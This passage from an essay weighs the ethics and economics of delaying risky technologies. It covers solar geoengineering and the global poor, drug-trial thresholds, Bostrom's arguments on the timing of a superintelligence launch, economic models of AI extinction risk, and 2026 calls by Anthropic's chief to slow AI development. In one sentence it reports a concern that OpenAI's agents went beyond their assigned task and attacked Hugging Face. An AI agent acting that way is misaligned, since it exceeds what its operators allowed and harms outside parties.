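The most widely studied form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray particles, or gases that form them, into the upper atmosphere. The particles would reflect some sunlight into space and cool the Earth within a few years, as happened after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. This would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes most of the warming.

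Joshua Horton and David Keith argued in *Solar Geoengineering and Obligations to the Global Poor* (2016) that rich countries have a moral obligation to research solar geoengineering. Poor people in hot countries suffer most from climate change and have the least money to protect themselves. Even rapid cuts in emissions would take decades to help them, while reflecting sunlight might reduce the damage much sooner. Their conclusion is more modest than Bostrom's, since research does not commit anyone to deployment, but it rests on the same idea that delay harms the worse off most.

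In their reply, *Evoking Equity as a Rationale for Solar Geoengineering Research?* (2018), Jane Flegal and Aarti Gupta found that experts who appealed to fairness mostly treated it as a scientific question about who would gain or lose, which more modelling could answer. That leaves out whether poor people have any say in what counts as a gain, or in whether the research should happen. Supporters can fairly answer that they are trying to find out how poor people would fare, and that ignorance would not help the poor either. But even good forecasts of poor people's interests would not show that they had given their permission.

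The forecasts are less encouraging than the general argument suggests. IT-Online's *Geoengineering alone won’t save Africa from deadly heat* (2026) reports on a University of Cape Town study that simulated spraying enough particles to hold warming at about 1.5°C. In the simulation, spraying offset more than 85% of the effect of climate change on dangerous heat and humidity in Africa, but lowered the overall risk from heat stress by less than 38%. The overall risk also depends on how many people live in hot places and how poor they are, which spraying would not change. Healthcare, better housing and access to cooling would protect people from heat with or without spraying.

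Yacob Mulugetta, Bhebhe and Hällström, in *Solar Geoengineering Is a Dangerous Distraction*, argue that Africans have the most to lose if solar geoengineering fails, and reject the claim that they have the most to gain from it. Changes in rainfall could bring longer droughts to the Sahel, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had hidden would soon return. This challenges the first premise, because families who depend on rain to grow their food have a safety-first reason to refuse such a gamble.

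### What publics and governments have said

Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages about solar geoengineering and ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air (*Public Perceptions and Support of Climate Intervention Technologies across the Global North and Global South*, 2024). People in the poorer countries of the Global South were more positive about the benefits and more supportive than people in the North. The main reasons, particularly for solar geoengineering, appeared to be that they were younger and felt more threatened by climate change. People in the South were also more worried that solar geoengineering would spread risks unfairly between rich and poor countries, and that these technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

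This is some of the best evidence that people in poorer countries may want a risky technology more than people in richer ones do. However, most respondents knew little about the subject, and a survey of this kind reaches few of the very poorest. The findings on age also complicate the argument about a launch. Support was higher where people were younger, whereas Bostrom expects the old to be in the greater hurry. Both can be true, because young people will live through more of climate change, while old people have less time to wait for a cure for ageing. But this means the people with the most to lose from delay are not always those with the least time left.

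Governments in the same regions have been much more hostile. In 2024, African countries, supported by Fiji, Vanuatu, Mexico and Colombia, helped defeat a Swiss proposal for a UN resolution on solar geoengineering. Mulugetta and colleagues say that these countries preferred an international agreement not to use the technology at all. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, points to a series of decisions by African ministers in favour of such an agreement and to growing support among small Pacific island states (*Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, 2026). She also reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment.

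African positions vary. Ghanaian Times' *Experts urge caution as Ghana explores solar radiation modification* reports on a workshop in Accra where a Ghanaian minister said his country needed to take part in international discussions. An adviser to African climate negotiators said there that the continent must not become a testing ground for technologies from elsewhere.

Ministers who oppose geoengineering may be ignoring their citizens, or they may know more about the risks and about who would control the technology. The survey can't settle this, because people can support geoengineering in general and still reject a particular plan run by a foreign power. Either way, nobody can claim that the world's poor have asked for geoengineering to move quickly, since the governments that represent many of them oppose it, even though some of their citizens are open to the idea.

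No government has decided to deploy the technology, and nobody has clear authority to make that decision for the world. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's research office, notes that there is no dedicated, binding international framework even for research. Worldwide research funding totaled about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, half of it from public sources. In 2025 alone, companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million.

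### What carries over to an irreversible risk

The reasoning behind the cancer thresholds also applies to launching a superintelligence, but the thresholds are different. Suppose a superintelligence has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Developers can run one test, which is as informative as the trial in the earlier example. If the system fails the test, they repair it and launch a safe version later. A successful launch gives everyone still alive 1,400 more years of life. The table shows the highest chance of passing an unsafe system that would be in the interest of people with different life expectancies.

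| Expected years left | If repairs take one year | If repairs take ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 3% |

People closer to death should still accept a weaker test, as in cancer trials. But if repairs take a year, even someone with ten years left should want a stricter standard than the 2.5% that regulators apply to ordinary drugs, because a false rejection would only make most people wait, while a false approval would kill them. If repairs take ten years, however, the wait is nearly as bad for a dying person as a failed launch. The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers could fix a system that failed its test. Bostrom expects safety work to be fastest once the system exists, which would make a strict test less harmful to the dying.

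The experience of the AIDS activists also applies to transformative technologies. They wanted drugs sooner, but some found that early access without good trials did not serve them, and they got better results by demanding larger trials. Sick people who want an early launch have at least as much reason to demand faster and better safety testing. They would also have reason to distrust a promise to test after the launch, since a company may by then have lost interest in testing.

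The parallel track gave a drug to volunteers while other people waited for the results. It has no counterpart for superintelligence, because nobody can launch a superintelligence only for people who are dying.

Early drug approval was worth it on average because a few large successes made up for many failures, but if launching a transformative technology killed everyone, no later success could make up for that.

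Drug regulators can also correct their mistakes, though slowly. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 US cancer drug approvals that were based on trials without a comparison group and that companies later withdrew, after an average of five years. The rules themselves came from earlier disasters. After a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed 107 people in 1937, Congress first required companies to prove that their drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused birth defects overseas, it also required proof that drugs worked.

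Gene drives and solar geoengineering would be harder to undo. Scientists might not be able to recall a gene drive once it had spread, and stopping solar geoengineering abruptly could itself be dangerous. A failure of either could do great harm, but people would probably survive to limit the damage and change the rules.

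## Future generations and the dispute over the pace of AI

If a launch killed everyone, no later generations would be born. The argument for an early launch leaves out that loss because, under its sixth premise, only people who exist now count. On the impersonal view, people who might exist later also count, and the loss is so large that the claims of today's sick and poor people barely affect the best launch date.

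### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom began with what humanity loses by developing slowly, since stars are already burning without anyone using their energy to support worthwhile lives. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10 trillion stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

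Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

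By his estimate, a year's delay would lose about 3 × 10²⁰ potential lives. Adding the 62 million people who die in a year would not noticeably change that total, even if each death counted a thousand times. Giving priority to the worse off therefore cannot bring the date forward by much.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each one adds to the total value, and that a life does not matter much less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks weaker versions of the last two assumptions would be enough. The argument also assumes that waiting is safe for humanity. If a war or an engineered pandemic could cause extinction first, and superintelligence would prevent it, the impersonal view also gives a reason against waiting.

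The loss from a year's delay could be much larger than one in a billion. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points (Growiec and Prettner 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*). The other dangers then make up nearly seven points, or roughly one in 1,200 a year. If a successful launch would remove them all, a year's delay would have to make the launch safer by a similar amount to be worthwhile.

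### The person-affecting reply

Bostrom also considered the view that only existing people matter. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Preventing extinction would be very important, but comparable to fighting poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of living that long below 1%, and the benefits to survivors might be enormous. Someone who takes this view must therefore balance safety against speed, because people could die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper analyzes this trade-off in detail.

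One reason for leaving future people out is that changing when a major technology arrives would change when couples conceive, and so which children are born. A person born after a late launch could not complain that an early one would have been better for them, because with an early launch they would not have existed, and if humanity died out, there would be nobody to complain.

This reasoning implies that a government does not wrong the victims when it buries nuclear waste that will leak in 200 years, if the policy also changes who will be alive by then, because those people would not otherwise have existed. Most people would still think the government had wronged them. The example is good evidence that harm to future people matters. It is weaker evidence of a duty to ensure that future people exist, since someone can object to poisoning later generations and see nothing wrong in choosing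 not to have children.

### What living people want for later generations

Even if only existing people count, many of them care about what happens after they die. Häggström, who cares about future generations himself, objects that Bostrom's discussion of concern for others includes only people alive today. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

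A fairly modest concern for humanity's survival can change the best launch date. Suppose a woman has ten years left and would gain 1,400 years from a successful launch, and the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. If she considers only her own life, her best delay is about four months. It rises to about ten months if she cares a tenth as much about humanity's survival as about the years she would gain, and to about seven years if she cares equally about both. For a person with 40 years left, caring equally about both raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 17.

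Surveys could show how strongly people care about humanity's future. Old people who want humanity to continue may also care strongly about a dying husband or wife, which would give them a reason to favor faster AI development.

Someone could also hold a mixed view, on which future people matter both for their own sake and because living people care about them. Simply adding the two kinds of value does not produce a compromise. Even if future lives count at 1% of the weight of present ones, there are so many of them that the answer remains about one in a billion. To be a compromise, a mixed view has to limit how much future people can count in total, for example by treating extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom wrote that mixed views might or might not favour safety above all, depending on what they include.

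### The price of one year

Suppose a successful launch would end almost all deaths. Postponing it by a year would then cost about 62 million lives, or 0.78% of eight billion people, provided the launch would have succeeded. If d is the share of people who die in a year and p is the present risk, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs when the risk falls by more than

(1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

If the present risk is 20%, it must fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The required fall is smaller, 0.4 points, if the present risk is 50%, because an immediate launch would then be less likely to save anyone. The table shows the fall required under each moral view if the present risk is 20%.

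| Who counts, and how much | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Existing people, each equally | 0.6 percentage points |
| Existing people, with double weight for those who would die during the year | 1.3 percentage points |
| Extinction counts ten times as much as the deaths of everyone now alive | 0.06 percentage points |
| All future people, if success also removes other extinction risks of 1 in 1,200 a year | 0.07 percentage points |
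| All future people, ignoring other extinction risks | 0.0000001 percentage points |

The impersonal view is less extreme when other extinction risks are taken into account, but it still requires only about a ninth as much improvement as the person-affecting view.

The average also hides large differences between people. The person with ten years left in the earlier timing example needs a fall of more than eight points to accept the delay, but a healthy 20-year-old with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year should accept it for less than a tenth of a point.

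Even if the new medicine took 20 years to reach everyone, delaying its launch by a year would cause about as many extra deaths in total as it would if distribution were fast, because every stage of distribution would come a year later. But many of those deaths would occur later and among different people, so an earlier launch would save fewer of today's old and sick than it would with fast distribution.

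### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the value of a year of life with what a person spends on goods and services in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average yearly spending is about $40,000, so the ratio is about six.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. The growth is worth 10% of a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, so people should go on using AI. As they get richer, each extra dollar improves their lives less, so they value staying alive more highly relative to further growth. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times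 a year's consumption.

How long they should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a curvature of one, they should use it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of two, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use AI at all.

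In Jones's second model, AI is a single gamble that can lengthen life. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

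With a curvature of two or three, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption adds little. Each extra year of life adds a whole year's well-being, so halving mortality justifies a much larger gamble than infinite consumption does. Bostrom's high thresholds similarly depend much more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

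Jones also found that caring more about the future can make a society accept more risk. With a curvature of two, if AI makes consumption infinite and halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's planner must choose between using AI now and never using it. If a safer launch were possible later, future generations could live longer without the present risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk falls may be best.

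Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result. In their baseline, the curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. A planner acting for everyone should then accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should use it only if people could expect at least 196 years before that happened. With a curvature of one, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

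Their main calculations include faster growth but not longer lives, which accounts for part of the difference from Jones. Another part comes from how rich they assume people already are. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. Life at that level is already 99.5% as good as any amount of consumption could make it. The same formula would give an acceptable risk of 9% if people started at 47 times the minimum, and 49% if they started at twice the minimum.

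Neither paper models rich and poor people separately. Each has one planner who treats everyone's consumption as equal, and Growiec and Prettner deliberately set aside aversion to inequality. But Jones observes that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble for a much higher standard of living. In his first model, with a curvature of two, someone at the US average should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone with half that consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice as much.

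This agrees with the first premise of the argument for an early launch, but the model is of little use for studying the very poor. Below about $11,400 of consumption a year, it values a year of life at less than that year's consumption, which makes little sense because people must be alive to consume. Many people in poor countries consume far less than $11,400 a year. A better model would need to describe their lives separately and include the chance that the growth never reaches them.

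### The call to slow down

By late 2026 the leaders of some AI companies were asking for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes its models more capable (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked the company Hugging Face.

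According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He wants the extra time before the most dangerous systems exist, whereas Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once developers can test the final system. Amodei argues that researchers can already learn a great deal from current models.

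If a launch would end most deaths, delaying it by two years would lead to about 125 million more deaths. If the present risk is 20%, the delay would need to lower it by about 1.3 percentage points to save more existing people than would die because of it, so halving the risk would be far more than enough. For a person with ten years left to live, halving the risk would justify a one-year delay but not a two-year delay, which would require a reduction of nearly 18 points.

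According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Others doubted Anthropic's commitment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outsiders inspect its work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company, had accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

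### Anthropic's delay and the proposed speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and its alignment with human values. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. Smaller research projects continued.

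Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. The company also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Four successive waits of 90 days would add about a year.

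If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a successful launch by six weeks, about seven million people would die in the meantime. If the present risk were 20%, reducing it by less than 0.1 percentage points would make up for those deaths. But a delay at one company might not postpone the launch at all. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends on trustworthy regulators and would help the largest companies keep out competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay, so it also had a financial interest in the rules.

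Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised Amodei's essay from the other side. He agreed that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should stay liable for harm. But he thought Anthropic's safety standards were still far too low, and complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. If they cannot, an extra year or two would do much less good, and even a person-affecting case for slowing down would need either a much longer delay or some other way of making AI safe.

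### Appeals to the sick and the poor

In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Both cases illustrate the harm delay can do. Amodei gives them as reasons for building AI, but he still recommends slowing down. These positions are consistent if he expects the extra time to prevent more deaths than it allows.

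Amodei says less about the poor. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), his January essay, lists economic development among AI's possible benefits, and the September essay mentions faster growth and abundance. It does not follow that poor people would want the technology sooner, or that they would receive an equal share.

Trump and the Global Times argued about national rivalry, and Le Pogam about regulators and competition. None of them represents an organisation of patients, old people or poor people, and such organisations might disagree with one another about a two-year delay.
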